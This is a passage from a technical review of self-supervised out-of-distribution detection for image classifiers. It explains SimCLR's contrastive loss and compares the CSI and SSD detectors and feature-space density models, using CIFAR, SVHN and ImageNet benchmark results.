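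It can also fail if a transformation hardly changes the ID images. An 8 looks much the same after a horizontal flip, so a network trained to recognise flipped 8s learns little. It detected 3s with an AUROC of 0.646, whereas a network trained the same way on 3s detected 8s with an AUROC of 0.957. Replacing the flip with a shift of seven pixels raised the AUROC for the network trained on 8s to 0.919.

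Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, split transformation prediction into separate predictions of rotation, vertical shift and horizontal shift. Their network's AUROC averaged 0.901 across the ten CIFAR-10 classes. A detector trained to separate the ID class from a large, varied collection of OOD images reached only 0.873. When the transformation network was also trained on that collection, its AUROC rose to 0.956.

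They also added rotation prediction to a supervised CIFAR-10 classifier and combined the rotation errors with the classifier's uncertainty. AUROC rose from 0.919 to 0.989 against SVHN and from 0.872 to 0.909 against CIFAR-100. FPR95 fell from 25.7% to 2.7% against SVHN, but only from 45.9% to 44.9% against CIFAR-100. Cats and leopards have a similar upright posture, so rotation errors may do little to help detect near OOD images.

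### The contrastive loss

A network can predict rotations without being able to tell two upright horses apart. Contrastive learning requires finer distinctions, because the network must match altered copies of the same image. The standard example is SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020). *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (2025) still uses it as the main example because many later algorithms took it as a reference point.

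SimCLR takes a batch of N images and makes two copies of each, altered by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. A network called the encoder computes a feature vector h for each of the 2N copies. A small additional network, the projection head, turns h into a vector z, which the loss uses. The similarity of copies i and j is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

s_ij = z_iᵀz_j / (‖z_i‖ ‖z_j‖)

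It is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. The similarities of all pairs form a 2N × 2N matrix. If copies i and j come from the same image, the loss for copy i is

ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(s_ij/τ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(s_ik/τ) ]

Chen and colleagues call this loss NT-Xent, for normalized temperature-scaled cross entropy. The fraction can be read as the probability of picking the right partner for copy i from all the other copies in the batch. The partner is called the positive, and the remaining 2(N − 1) copies are called the negatives. The temperature, τ, is a number greater than zero.

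A batch of two photographs, one of a cat and one of a truck, is enough to show the calculation. Suppose the network produces these similarities:

| | Cat 1 | Cat 2 | Truck 1 | Truck 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat 1 | – | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Cat 2 | 0.9 | – | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Truck 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | – | 0.8 |
| Truck 2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.8 | – |

Dividing the similarities in the top row by τ = 0.5 gives 1.8, 0.4 and 0.2. Their exponentials are 6.05, 1.49 and 1.22, which add up to 8.76. The loss for the first copy of the cat is −ln(6.05/8.76) = 0.371. For the second copy, the exponentials are 6.05, 1.82 and 1.00, and the loss is 0.383. The cat photograph's average loss is 0.377. If the network gave all the copies the same vector, every similarity would be 1 and the loss would be ln 3, or about 1.10.

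Without the negatives, the sum would contain only the positive, so the fraction would always be 1 and the loss would be zero whatever the network did. Because SimCLR has no labels, it also treats a second cat in the batch as a negative, so the loss pushes apart different images of the same class. Larger batches supply more negatives, and in a batch of 8,192 images, each copy has 16,382.

The temperature τ determines how strongly the loss concentrates on the negatives most similar to the copy. In the example, the first copy of the truck has a similarity of 0.2 to the first copy of the cat, and the second copy of the truck has a similarity of 0.1. The first truck copy therefore contributes 1.2 times as much to the repulsion as the second at τ = 0.5, but 2.7 times as much at τ = 0.1.

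Chen and colleagues compared temperatures by training a linear classifier on ImageNet features from the frozen encoder. The classifier's accuracy was 64.4% at τ = 0.1, 59.7% at 0.05 and 58.0% at 1. The network matched views of the same image more accurately at 0.05 than at 0.1, so more accurate matching does not guarantee more useful features.

One reason is that two crops of the same photograph usually have similar colours, so the network could match them by colour alone. Distorting the colours removes this clue.

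The alterations also determine what information the vectors z can lose. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues included rotation among the alterations, so that differently rotated copies of an image counted as positives. A small network could recover the rotation from h 67.6% of the time, but from z only 25.6% of the time, barely above the 25% expected by chance. Any alteration used to make positives may therefore be hard to detect later, especially from z.

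### Adding contrastive training to a classifier

Winkens and colleagues used contrastive training to preserve information that a classifier might discard. They illustrated the problem with points in a plane whose two classes differ only in the horizontal coordinate. A classifier does not need the vertical coordinate to separate the classes, so an OOD point far above both can have the same features as an ordinary point. In this example, adding contrastive training to classifier training raised the AUROC from 0.67 to 1.00, because the contrastive loss encourages the model to learn any feature that helps distinguish individual points.

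Their method first trains the encoder for many epochs with the contrastive loss alone. A shorter second stage adds the classification loss:

L = L_con + λ · L_class

λ sets the weight of the classification loss. This stage uses label smoothing, which makes the classifier's target slightly less than 100% for the correct class. With a target of 100%, the network could keep reducing its loss by spreading the features further apart. Smoothing makes each class form a tighter cluster, which a Gaussian should describe better.

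For each class, Winkens and colleagues then fit a Gaussian with its own mean and covariance to the encoder's features h. The score is the highest density under any of them, here given as twice the log-density:

s(x) = max_c [ −(h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (h − μ_c) − log((2π)ⁿ det Σ_c) ]

A low value marks an image as OOD. The determinant is necessary because each class now has its own covariance, and a widely spread Gaussian has a lower peak density than a compact one. The features have n = 6,144 dimensions, but CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training images per class. An ordinary covariance estimate from those images has no inverse, so a direct implementation needs regularization or additional samples, such as altered copies of the images.

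The method needs labels for the classification loss and the class Gaussians, but no OOD examples. It leaves out the 2018 distance detector's pixel changes and combination of layers, since choosing the best layer weights would require OOD data. SSD removed the need for labels in 2021.

Winkens and colleagues trained the same large network with and without each component. The table gives the AUROC for three pairs of datasets, with the ID data named first.

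| Training | CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 / SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 0.639 | 0.811 | 0.967 |
| With label smoothing | 0.741 | 0.908 | 0.992 |
| With contrastive training | 0.721 | 0.909 | 0.988 |
| With both | 0.783 | 0.929 | 0.995 |

Contrastive training helps most on the two CIFAR pairs, which have the most room for improvement. But label smoothing alone helps about as much as contrastive training alone. Adding contrastive training to label smoothing raises the AUROC by a further 0.042, 0.021 and 0.003. Much of the total improvement therefore comes from label smoothing.

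The comparison with earlier methods is also closer than it appears from the table. Winkens and colleagues list 0.775, 0.882 and 0.991 for the 2018 distance detector on the same pairs, although it was tuned on OOD data. A classifier trained with a separate set of outliers reached 0.933 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, slightly above the joint method's 0.929.

Joint training also made the results for individual images more consistent from one training run to the next. In five runs with different starting weights, Winkens and colleagues ranked each CIFAR-100 image against the CIFAR-10 test images. The standard deviation of an image's percentile rank across runs averaged 20.7 points for the plain classifier and 10.6 for the full method. They suggest that a plain classifier learns features useful for near OOD detection only by chance.

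The detector's worst remaining mistakes included accepting pickup trucks and buses as CIFAR-10's trucks and cars. These classes are also among the hardest to separate from CIFAR-10 when labelled examples of both are available, according to their confusion log probability, which measures how easily a classifier mixes up two datasets.

### Rotated copies as negatives

Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) developed *CSI* (contrasting shifted instances), a contrastive detector that can work without labels. SimCLR normally leaves rotation out of its augmentations because treating rotated copies as positives can make the features worse for classification. CSI instead uses rotated copies as negatives, so the network learns to separate an image from versions of itself that resemble OOD data.

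Before applying SimCLR, they rotate every image by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° and treat the four versions as different images. A batch of two photographs becomes eight images, and SimCLR makes two altered copies of each, for 16 in total. Each copy has one positive and 14 negatives, six of which come from other rotations of the same photograph. The network also learns to predict the rotation, as in the earlier transformation detectors.

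The basic score compares a new image x with every training image x_m:

s(x) = max_m sim(z(x_m), z(x)) · ‖z(x)‖

Here sim is the cosine similarity, and a low score marks an image as OOD. An image with a similarity of 0.9 to its nearest training image scores 18 if its vector has a length of 20, and 9 if the length is 10.

The use of length is surprising because the contrastive loss depends only on the angles between vectors. Tack and colleagues found that length helps with detection, and suggested that training makes the vectors of ID images longer. This may happen because a training step that changes only a vector's direction is perpendicular to the vector, which slightly increases its length.

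The full CSI score applies this calculation to all four rotations of the test image, comparing each with training images rotated by the same angle. It then adds the rotation predictor's scores for the correct angles and averages the results over random alterations of the image.

To measure the effect of each component, Tack and colleagues trained on one CIFAR-10 class at a time and tested against the other nine.

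| Training | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| SimCLR | 0.879 |
| SimCLR with rotated copies as positives | 0.765 |
| SimCLR with rotated copies as negatives | 0.916 |
| Rotation prediction alone | 0.886 |
| CSI (rotated negatives and rotation prediction) | 0.943 |

Plain SimCLR comes close to the 0.901 of the 2019 transformation detector. Treating rotations as positives makes detection much worse, which is consistent with the finding that z then loses nearly all information about rotation. But CSI's rotated negatives do not improve the features for classification. A linear classifier trained on all ten classes was 90.2% accurate with CSI features and 90.5% with SimCLR features.

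CSI needs a transformation that makes ID images look unfamiliar. Tack and colleagues propose choosing one by checking how well a plain SimCLR detector separates the original images from transformed ones, which requires no OOD data. Of the six transformations they tested on CIFAR-10, rotation was the easiest to detect (0.852) and produced the most useful negatives. But a rotated photograph of a texture still looks like an ordinary texture. On a texture dataset, using rotated images as negatives made detection worse than with plain SimCLR, while using images with added noise improved it.

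Trained on all of CIFAR-10 without labels, CSI reached an AUROC of 0.998 against SVHN and 0.892 against CIFAR-100. On the CIFAR-100 test, a detector that predicts rotations and shifts reached 0.823 with the same type of network, and the best result in the 2026 comparison of generative methods was 0.830.

CSI also did better than an ordinary classifier trained with labels on the same type of network. That classifier, scored by its highest class probability, reached 0.858 against CIFAR-100. A version of CSI that uses labels reached 0.922, so labels still helped on this near-OOD pair.

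Tack and colleagues found that two other common test sets, resized versions of LSUN and ImageNet, were too easy because incorrect resizing had left artefacts that a detector could pick up from simple image statistics. With correctly resized images, CSI's AUROC fell from 0.975 to 0.903 on LSUN and from 0.976 to 0.933 on ImageNet. The rotation-only detector's AUROC fell further on LSUN, from 0.892 to 0.777.

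## 2021: SSD, a detector trained without labels

By the end of 2020, two detectors used contrastive training. Winkens and colleagues fitted Gaussians to contrastive features, which required class labels. CSI worked without labels but needed rotated negatives, a rotation predictor and a comparison with the training images. SSD, which Sehwag and colleagues published in March 2021, uses only ordinary contrastive training and the Mahalanobis distance.

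The hypothesis behind SSD was that a network trained on unlabelled images would learn what those images typically contain. An image without that content should then lie far from the ID data in feature space.

### The algorithm

SSD sets aside some of the unlabelled ID images for calibration and trains a network on the rest. The network in the main experiments is a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network that turns an image into 2,048 features. Sehwag and colleagues trained it for 500 epochs with SimCLR's contrastive loss at a temperature of 0.5. They used batches of 512 images, so each altered copy of an image had one positive and 1,022 negatives.

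After training, SSD drops the projection head and divides the encoder's feature vector f(x) by its length:

z = f(x) / ‖f(x)‖

SSD scales each feature vector to length 1, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8). This discards the original length, which CSI uses as part of its score. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) recommends the same step for ordinary classifiers, because their feature lengths often vary far more than they would under a Gaussian model.

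The general version of SSD then divides the training features into clusters with k-means. This algorithm alternates between assigning each vector to the nearest cluster centre and moving each centre to the average of its vectors. SSD computes a mean μ_m and a covariance matrix Σ_m for every cluster m, and scores a new image by its squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest one:

S(x) = min_m (z − μ_m)ᵀ Σ_m⁻¹ (z − μ_m)

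With a single cluster, there is no minimum to take over clusters, and the training images score about 2,048 on average, which is the number of features.

With 1,000 calibration images and a target of accepting 95% of ID inputs, the threshold goes just above the 950th lowest score. Training images would be a poor substitute because the network and the covariance matrix were fitted to them, so the images' scores may be too low.

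None of these steps uses a label or an OOD image. SSD scores an image with one pass through the network, a stored mean and a stored matrix. CSI instead compares four rotations of the image with stored training features, although Tack and colleagues describe how to make this more efficient by storing only a subset of the features.

### Why one cluster was enough

The 2018 distance detector used one mean per class, which would give ten clusters for CIFAR-10. Sehwag and colleagues tested different numbers of clusters on features from each of the network's four main blocks, with CIFAR-100 as the OOD data. AUROC rose with the number of clusters for the first three blocks but fell for the last. Because the last block gave the best results overall, they used one cluster in all later experiments. The survey by Salehi and colleagues describes SSD as a method with several clusters, but SSD's published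 scores come from the version with one.

The paper reports this without explaining it. One possible reason is that the contrastive loss treats every image as its own class, so training doesn't directly push the network to group cats in one place and trucks in another. Classifier training does, and more clusters did help with classifier features. But a single cluster also worked best when the contrastive loss used labels to pull each class together, so this cannot be the full explanation.

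Another possible reason is that the covariance matrices are hard to estimate. A matrix for 2,048 features has about 2.1 million distinct entries. One cluster can use all of CIFAR-10's training images to estimate them, while ten clusters would have about 5,000 images each. With 100 clusters, each would have about 500, and the ordinary covariance estimate would have no inverse. Small clusters are less of a problem in earlier blocks, which produce fewer features.

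### Why dividing by the variance helps

The squared Euclidean distance is the sum of the squared deviations along the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. The squared Mahalanobis distance first divides each squared deviation by the corresponding eigenvalue, which is the variance in that direction.

Sehwag and colleagues measured how well each direction on its own separates CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. The directions with the highest variance separated them least, yet they dominate the Euclidean distance because their deviations are the largest. In the Mahalanobis distance, every direction contributes 1 on average for ID data, so the high-variance directions no longer dominate.

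Suppose each image has two independent Gaussian features. The first has a variance of 100 and the same distribution for ID and OOD images. The second has a variance of 1, and its mean is 4 higher for OOD images. The average squared Euclidean distance from the ID mean is 101 for ID images and 117 for OOD images. This difference of 16 is small compared with the standard deviation of the squared distances for ID images, about 141. The average squared Mahalanobis distances are 2 and 18, which also differ by 16, but the standard deviation for ID images is only 2.

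The formula gives every direction equal weight, whether or not it is informative. This works if enough of the low-variance directions help to separate the datasets. The published measurement covers only one pair of datasets, and other OOD data could differ from CIFAR-10 mainly in the high-variance directions. Equal weighting also relies on accurate variance estimates. If the estimated variance in some direction is half the true value, that direction counts twice as much as it should.

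### Results against other label-free detectors

The table gives AUROCs in percent, so 50 is chance. In each column heading, the ID data come first.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 / SVHN | CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 2.5 | 51.3 | 3.0 | 51.4 |
| Variational autoencoder | 2.4 | 52.8 | 2.6 | 47.1 |
| PixelCNN++ | 15.8 | 52.4 | – | – |
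| Deep SVDD | 14.5 | 52.1 | 16.3 | 51.4 |
| Rotation prediction | 97.9 | 81.2 | 94.4 | 50.1 |
| CSI | 99.8 | 89.2 | – | – |
| SSD | 99.6 | 90.6 | 94.9 | 69.6 |

An autoencoder compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it, and the reconstruction error is the outlier score. Deep SVDD trains a network to map ID images close to a fixed point and uses the distance from that point as the score. Like PixelCNN++'s likelihood, both score house numbers as more normal than the photographs they were fitted on. On the two CIFAR pairs, all four older methods perform close to chance.

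The rotation row shows that contrastive training adds only 1.7 and 0.5 points on SVHN, which rotation-trained features already detect well, but 9.4 and 19.5 points on the CIFAR pairs. Sehwag and colleagues report an average advantage of 9.6%, which is a relative figure; the absolute difference is 7.8 percentage points.

CSI and SSD perform almost equally well. SSD leads by 1.4 points on CIFAR-100, partly because it uses a larger network. With a ResNet-18, the type of network CSI used, SSD scored 89.5 and CSI 89.2. CSI's rotated negatives therefore brought no clear benefit on this pair of datasets.

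A detector with a high AUROC can still make many errors at a usable threshold. When SSD accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 test images, it also accepts 2.0% of SVHN images and 50.7% of CIFAR-100 images. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, it accepts 89.4% of CIFAR-10 images, while random guessing would accept 95%. The AUROC of 90.6 also depends on which classes are missing from the training data. When *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) held out some of CIFAR-10's classes as OOD data, SSD's score on SimCLR features averaged only 77.6.

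Larger pretrained networks have since passed SSD's 2021 results on the CIFAR pairs. In 2026, Barkley and colleagues used the same distance from a single mean on features from DINOv3, a large self-supervised network, without training it further. They reached 97.0 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, but their 98.3 against SVHN is below SSD's 99.6. For CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, another of their label-free scores reached 94.3.

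### Comparison with supervised features

To find out how much labels matter, Sehwag and colleagues trained the same type of network as a classifier for the same number of epochs and measured Mahalanobis distance on its features. They used the two CIFAR datasets, ImageNet and STL-10 as ID data. STL-10 is a collection of 96 × 96 photographs with 5,000 labelled training images. The OOD data included textures, indoor and outdoor scenes, and computer-generated blobs.

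They write that SSD did better on 56% of sixteen dataset pairs, but their table lists 23. SSD leads on 15 of these, ties on three and trails on five. The figures in the text match the table if one leaves out the scene datasets and ImageNet-O, so they probably date from an earlier draft. Some of the results are:

| ID data | OOD data | SSD | Supervised features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 99.6 | 99.6 |
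| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 90.6 | 90.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 69.6 | 55.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures | 82.9 | 98.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Blobs | 98.1 | 57.3 |
| STL-10 | CIFAR-100 | 94.8 | 84.0 |
| STL-10 | LSUN (scenes) | 88.8 | 66.8 |
| ImageNet | Textures | 95.4 | 85.1 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-O | 45.2 | 75.5 |

SSD loses by the widest margin on ImageNet-O, a set of photographs from classes outside ImageNet, chosen because a classifier confidently mistook them for ImageNet classes. SSD scores 45.2 there, which means it ranks these photographs as slightly more normal than ImageNet's own images.

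The ImageNet results may be unreliable, however. An appendix table gives almost the same figures with the two methods swapped, for example 85.4 for SSD and 95.4 for supervised features on textures. The table omits ImageNet-O, so it doesn't show which method scored 45.2. An editing note left in an online version of the paper also lists the ImageNet-O and STL-10 results among the numbers to double-check.

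STL-10 accounts for six of SSD's 15 wins. The classifier may have learned poor features because STL-10 has so few labelled images. Image size also complicates these results, because the researchers enlarged 32 × 32 OOD images to match STL-10, which blurred them. This could be why SSD detects CIFAR-100 more easily with STL-10 as the ID data than with CIFAR-10, even though STL-10 has a tenth as many training images.

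The comparison tests supervised features only with Mahalanobis distance, which can miss useful information from the labels. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, supervised features reach only 55.3 with this distance, but a classifier's highest class probability reaches 78.0, above SSD's 69.6. On CIFAR-100 against SVHN, SSD is better, at 94.9 compared with 78.9 for the class probability. Labels can therefore still help with near OOD data.

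The value of labels also depends on how detailed they are. When Sehwag and colleagues merged CIFAR-10's ten classes into five or two groups, the supervised detectors became much worse at detecting CIFAR-100. SSD ignores labels, so merging classes cannot affect it.

### Temperature, training time and data

The temperature of the contrastive loss has a large effect. The following results are for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against CIFAR-100:

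| Temperature | Classification accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 70.8% | 66.7 |
| 0.01 | 76.7% | 71.6 |
| 0.1 | 86.9% | 85.5 |
| 0.5 | 90.5% | 89.5 |

Sehwag and colleagues explain that at a low temperature the loss soon nears its minimum, so the features stop improving. In the earlier example with two copies each of a cat and a truck, the loss for the first cat copy was 0.371 at a temperature of 0.5. With the same similarities, it would be about 0.001 at a temperature of 0.1. Detection and classification improve together in this table, which suggests that both depend on the general quality of the features. The experiment included no temperature above 0.5, so it does not show that 0.5 is the best value.

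The number of epochs and the batch size mattered most for CIFAR-100, the hardest of the four OOD datasets in these tests. Early in training, SSD was worse than the supervised detector at recognising CIFAR-100, but caught up about halfway through. Network size made little difference for most of the OOD datasets.

More training images helped against all four. On STL-10, adding 10,000 unlabelled images to the original 5,000 raised the AUROC against CIFAR-100 from 94.7 to 99.4. A classifier could have used these images only after someone labelled them.

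These ablations make a later result hard to explain. Salhab, Ameyed and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence*, returned to several clusters of SimCLR features and reported an AUROC of 99.9 on both CIFAR pairs. Yet they trained a ResNet-50 for 300 epochs with batches of 256 images and a temperature of 0.1, and SSD's experiments suggest that such settings should make detection worse. Replacing their graph-based clustering with k-means barely changed the AUROC, so the clustering method doesn't explain the improvement either. The result needs independent replication before anyone relies on it.

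### Training on a single class

Sehwag and colleagues also tested SSD with one CIFAR-10 class as the ID data and the other nine as OOD. In this setting, the ordinary contrastive loss pushes apart images that all belong to the class the detector should treat as normal. They therefore lowered the temperature to 0.1 and added a small penalty that pulls each feature vector towards the average of its batch.

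SSD's AUROC averaged 90.0 over the ten classes, compared with 94.3 for CSI. CSI scored higher on every class, with the widest gaps for deer (93.9 against 84.8) and birds (93.1 against 84.2). So rotated negatives seem to help more when the ID data contain only one kind of object, perhaps because other images of the same class make poor negatives.

SSD matched the best earlier result on this test, an average of 90.1 from the 2019 detector that combined rotation and shift. Sehwag and colleagues reported that SSD outperformed all previous work, but their table omits that detector. Features from an untrained network averaged 57.5, which confirms that Mahalanobis distance is of little use without good features.

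### Using a few OOD examples

The first extension, SSD_k, is for users who already have some examples of the OOD data they expect. It fits a second mean and covariance to these examples and subtracts the distance to them:

S_k(x) = (z − μ_in)ᵀ Σ_in⁻¹ (z − μ_in) − (z − μ_ood)ᵀ Σ_ood⁻¹ (z − μ_ood)

An image scores high if it is far from the ID data and close to the OOD examples. Apart from a constant, the score is twice the logarithm of the ratio between two Gaussian densities, so SSD_k is a likelihood ratio in feature space.

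The method uses k examples from each OOD class. With k = 5, that means 50 images if CIFAR-10 is the OOD dataset and 500 if CIFAR-100 is. Either number is far below the 2,048 features, so the ordinary covariance matrix has many eigenvalues of zero and no inverse. Sehwag and colleagues solve this with a shrunk covariance estimate, which in a common form mixes the estimated matrix Σ̂ with a multiple of the identity matrix:

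Σ_shrunk = (1 − ρ) Σ̂ + ρ λ̄ I

Here λ̄ is the average eigenvalue, and the Ledoit-Wolf method chooses the weight ρ from the data. If two eigenvalues are 2 and 0 and ρ is 0.2, they become 1.8 and 0.2. The matrix can now be inverted, and directions in which the few examples happen not to vary no longer receive infinite weight. SSD_k also makes ten randomly altered copies of each example to enlarge the sample.

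With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution dataset and CIFAR-10 as the OOD dataset, five examples per class raised the AUROC from 69.6 to 78.3. Most of the gain came from shrinkage, which alone raised the AUROC to 77.1. With 1,000 OOD images, the number some earlier detectors used for tuning, the AUROC reached 89.4.

The paper gives average gains of 1.6 points for one example per class and 2.1 for five, but these also seem to come from the shorter list of pairs. Over all 23 pairs, the gains are 4.6 and 5.4. ImageNet-O alone accounts for about two fifths of the five-example gain, with its AUROC rising from 45.2 to 93.3. With STL-10 as the ID data, however, the extra examples lowered the AUROC against CIFAR-100 from 94.8 to 90.0.

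SSD_k doesn't treat the OOD data as unknown. Its OOD examples come from the same dataset as the OOD test images, so the gains apply to a kind of OOD input that the user has foreseen. On other kinds, it can do worse than plain SSD. For example, suppose a single feature has a variance of 1 for both groups, an ID mean of 0 and an OOD mean of 10. An input at 10 scores 100 − 0 = 100, and one at 0 scores 0 − 100 = −100, as they should. But an input at −10, which is just as far from the ID mean as the input at 10, scores 100 − 400 = −300. SSD_k would rate it as more normal than an input at the ID mean, whereas plain SSD would flag it.

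### Using class labels

The second extension, SSD+, is for ID data that do have labels. Winkens and colleagues had added a classification loss to the contrastive one, which meant choosing how to weight the two. SSD+ puts the labels into the contrastive loss itself by treating every copy of an image from the same class as a positive. If a batch contains N_y images with the label y of copy i, the loss for that copy is

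ℓ(i) = −log [ (1/(2N_y − 1)) Σ_{same class, k≠i} exp(s_ik/τ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(s_ik/τ) ]

When the batch contains only one image of a class, this loss is the ordinary contrastive loss for that image. In a batch of 512 CIFAR-10 images, each copy has about 101 positives instead of one, and the loss no longer pushes the features of two cat images apart. The detector still fits a single mean and covariance to all the features.

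| ID data / OOD data | SSD | Winkens and colleagues | SSD+ | SSD+ with five OOD examples per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 99.6 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 99.6 |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 90.6 | 92.9 | 93.4 | 94.1 |
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 94.9 | 95.6 | 98.2 | 97.4 |
| CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | 69.6 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 84.1 |
| Average | 88.7 | 91.6 | 92.4 | 93.8 |

Labels raise SSD's average by 3.7 points, and SSD+ beats Winkens and colleagues' earlier combination of contrastive and supervised training by 0.8, with a narrower network. But for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, Sehwag and colleagues obtained SSD+'s 78.3 by training a small classifier on the features and using its class probabilities as the score. With Mahalanobis distance, SSD+ reached 72.1 on this pair, only 2.5 points more than SSD without labels. Using that figure would lower SSD+'s average to 90.9, below the 91.6 of Winkens and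 colleagues.

SSD+ uses labels for the ID data, but they do not always improve detection. With STL-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, SSD+ scored 92.4, compared with 94.8 for SSD. Special training for detection has also become less attractive since 2021. Müller and Hein found that newer classifiers from the ConvNeXt and EVA families clearly outperform SSD+ with a ResNet-50 when Mahalanobis distance is applied to their normalized features after training.

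## 2020 to 2026: why density works better on learned features than on pixels

SSD is a likelihood-based detector, like the generative models that failed in 2018. It fits a Gaussian to the features of ID images. In d dimensions, a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ has the density

p(z) = (2π)^(−d/2) · (det Σ)^(−1/2) · exp[−½ (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

Taking the negative logarithm gives

−log p(z) = ½ (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) + ½ log[(2π)ᵈ det Σ]

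The last term is the same for every image, so squared Mahalanobis distance and negative log-likelihood rank images identically. Yet Sehwag and colleagues report an AUROC of 99.6% for SSD and 15.8% for PixelCNN++ likelihood, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and SVHN as the OOD data.

SSD and pixel-based likelihood detectors differ in both the data they model and the density model they fit. An encoder computes its features from the pixels, so the features cannot contain information about the image that the pixels lack. SSD's advantage must come from what the encoder discards, how it arranges what it keeps, or the simpler density model.

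### What a pixel likelihood includes

Let z = f(x) be the features of an image x. Because the image determines its features, the log-probability of an image with whole-number pixel values splits exactly into two parts:

log p(x) = log p(z) + log p(x | z)

Here p(z) is the total probability of all images with the features z, and p(x | z) is the probability of this exact image among them. Suppose the features of a house number are 100 bits less probable than those of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph, but its smooth surfaces make the remaining detail 3,400 bits easier to predict. The pixel log-likelihood of the house number is then 3,300 bits higher than that of the photograph, about the gap found with Glow in 2018. A detector that uses only log p(z) correctly ranks the house number as less typical of CIFAR-10.

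Contrastive training can remove low-level detail from the features, because the network has to match copies of an image that differ in cropping, colour and sharpness. Pixel likelihoods are very sensitive to such detail, as the earlier experiments with lower contrast and faint noise showed.

Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about distances in pixel space in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*. Shifting an object sideways can move an image a long way in that space, while pictures of different objects can lie close together, so images cluster by colour, brightness and texture more than by content.

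SSD's features are only partly insensitive to such changes, because SSD takes the features from before the projection head, where more information about the changes remains. The temperature experiment by Sehwag and colleagues is also weak evidence for this explanation, because it does not identify which property of the features improved detection.

### Density models fitted to features

A more direct test is to fit a deep density model to features instead of pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues did this in 2020 using features from EfficientNet, a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet that produces 1,792 features per image. They trained a RealNVP flow on the features of each of three datasets and used the other two as OOD data. The table compares these flows' AUROCs, in percent, with those of RealNVP flows trained on pixels.

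| ID data | OOD data | Flow on pixels | Flow on features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 6.0 | 73.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 56.0 | 99.99 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 6.3 | 99.99 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 67.7 | 99.99 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98.4 | 99.98 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 99.0 | 100.00 |

The features have more than half as many dimensions as the 3,072 pixel values, so Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that high dimension alone cannot explain the failure on pixels. But they also switched from convolutional networks in the pixel flows to fully connected ones in the feature flows. Schirrmeister and colleagues found that the same change in Glow improved detection even on FashionMNIST's pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues' experiment also includes no near-OOD pair such as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and its encoder was trained with ImageNet's labels.

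Ding and colleagues repeated the test on a larger scale with diffusion models. They froze a pretrained encoder, computed features for the ImageNet training images, and trained a small diffusion model on them. To score an image, they follow a deterministic path that carries its feature vector z(0) to a noise vector z(1):

log p₀(z(0)) = log p₁(z(1)) + ∫₀¹ ∇·f(z(t), t) dt

This is a continuous version of the change-of-variables formula for flows. The function f gives the direction and speed of motion along the path, and the integral adds up how much f stretches or shrinks volume along the way.

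They compared this likelihood with two other scores that need no labels. KNN (k nearest neighbours) measures the distance to nearby training features, and Residual measures how much of a feature vector lies outside the main directions of ID variation. The figures are AUROCs in percent, averaged over four OOD datasets.

| Encoder | KNN | Residual | Diffusion likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 66.6 | 65.5 | 63.8 |
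| DINO | 87.3 | 90.0 | 87.2 |
| DINOv2 | 93.1 | 92.2 | 93.2 |
| ViT trained with labels | 92.5 | 92.7 | 95.2 |

MAE and DINO allow an unusually clean comparison because both encoders are transformers of the same size, produce 768 features and were trained on ImageNet without labels. DINO learns to give matching outputs for differently cropped and recoloured copies of an image. MAE learns to fill in hidden patches, so it must keep pixel detail. The diffusion likelihood does 23 points better with DINO's features than with MAE's. With MAE's features, it ranks iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs, as more normal than ImageNet (41.4), and the other two scores also fall below 50.

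This supports the idea that features work better when training encourages the encoder to ignore low-level detail. Non-contrastive training can also achieve this. DINO uses no negatives, and the encoder with the best diffusion result learned by predicting class labels.

### Directions in which familiar images barely vary

A Gaussian can also fail on features. If foreign data have mean μ_q and covariance Σ_q, their average squared Mahalanobis distance is

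E_q[S] = Tr(Σ⁻¹ Σ_q) + (μ_q − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ_q − μ)

The squared Mahalanobis distance of ID data averages d, the number of feature dimensions. OOD data average less than d if their mean is close to the ID mean μ and they vary less than the ID data, as in the second-order analysis of 2018. For SSD to succeed, OOD features must therefore have a different mean or vary more, especially in directions where ID features vary little.

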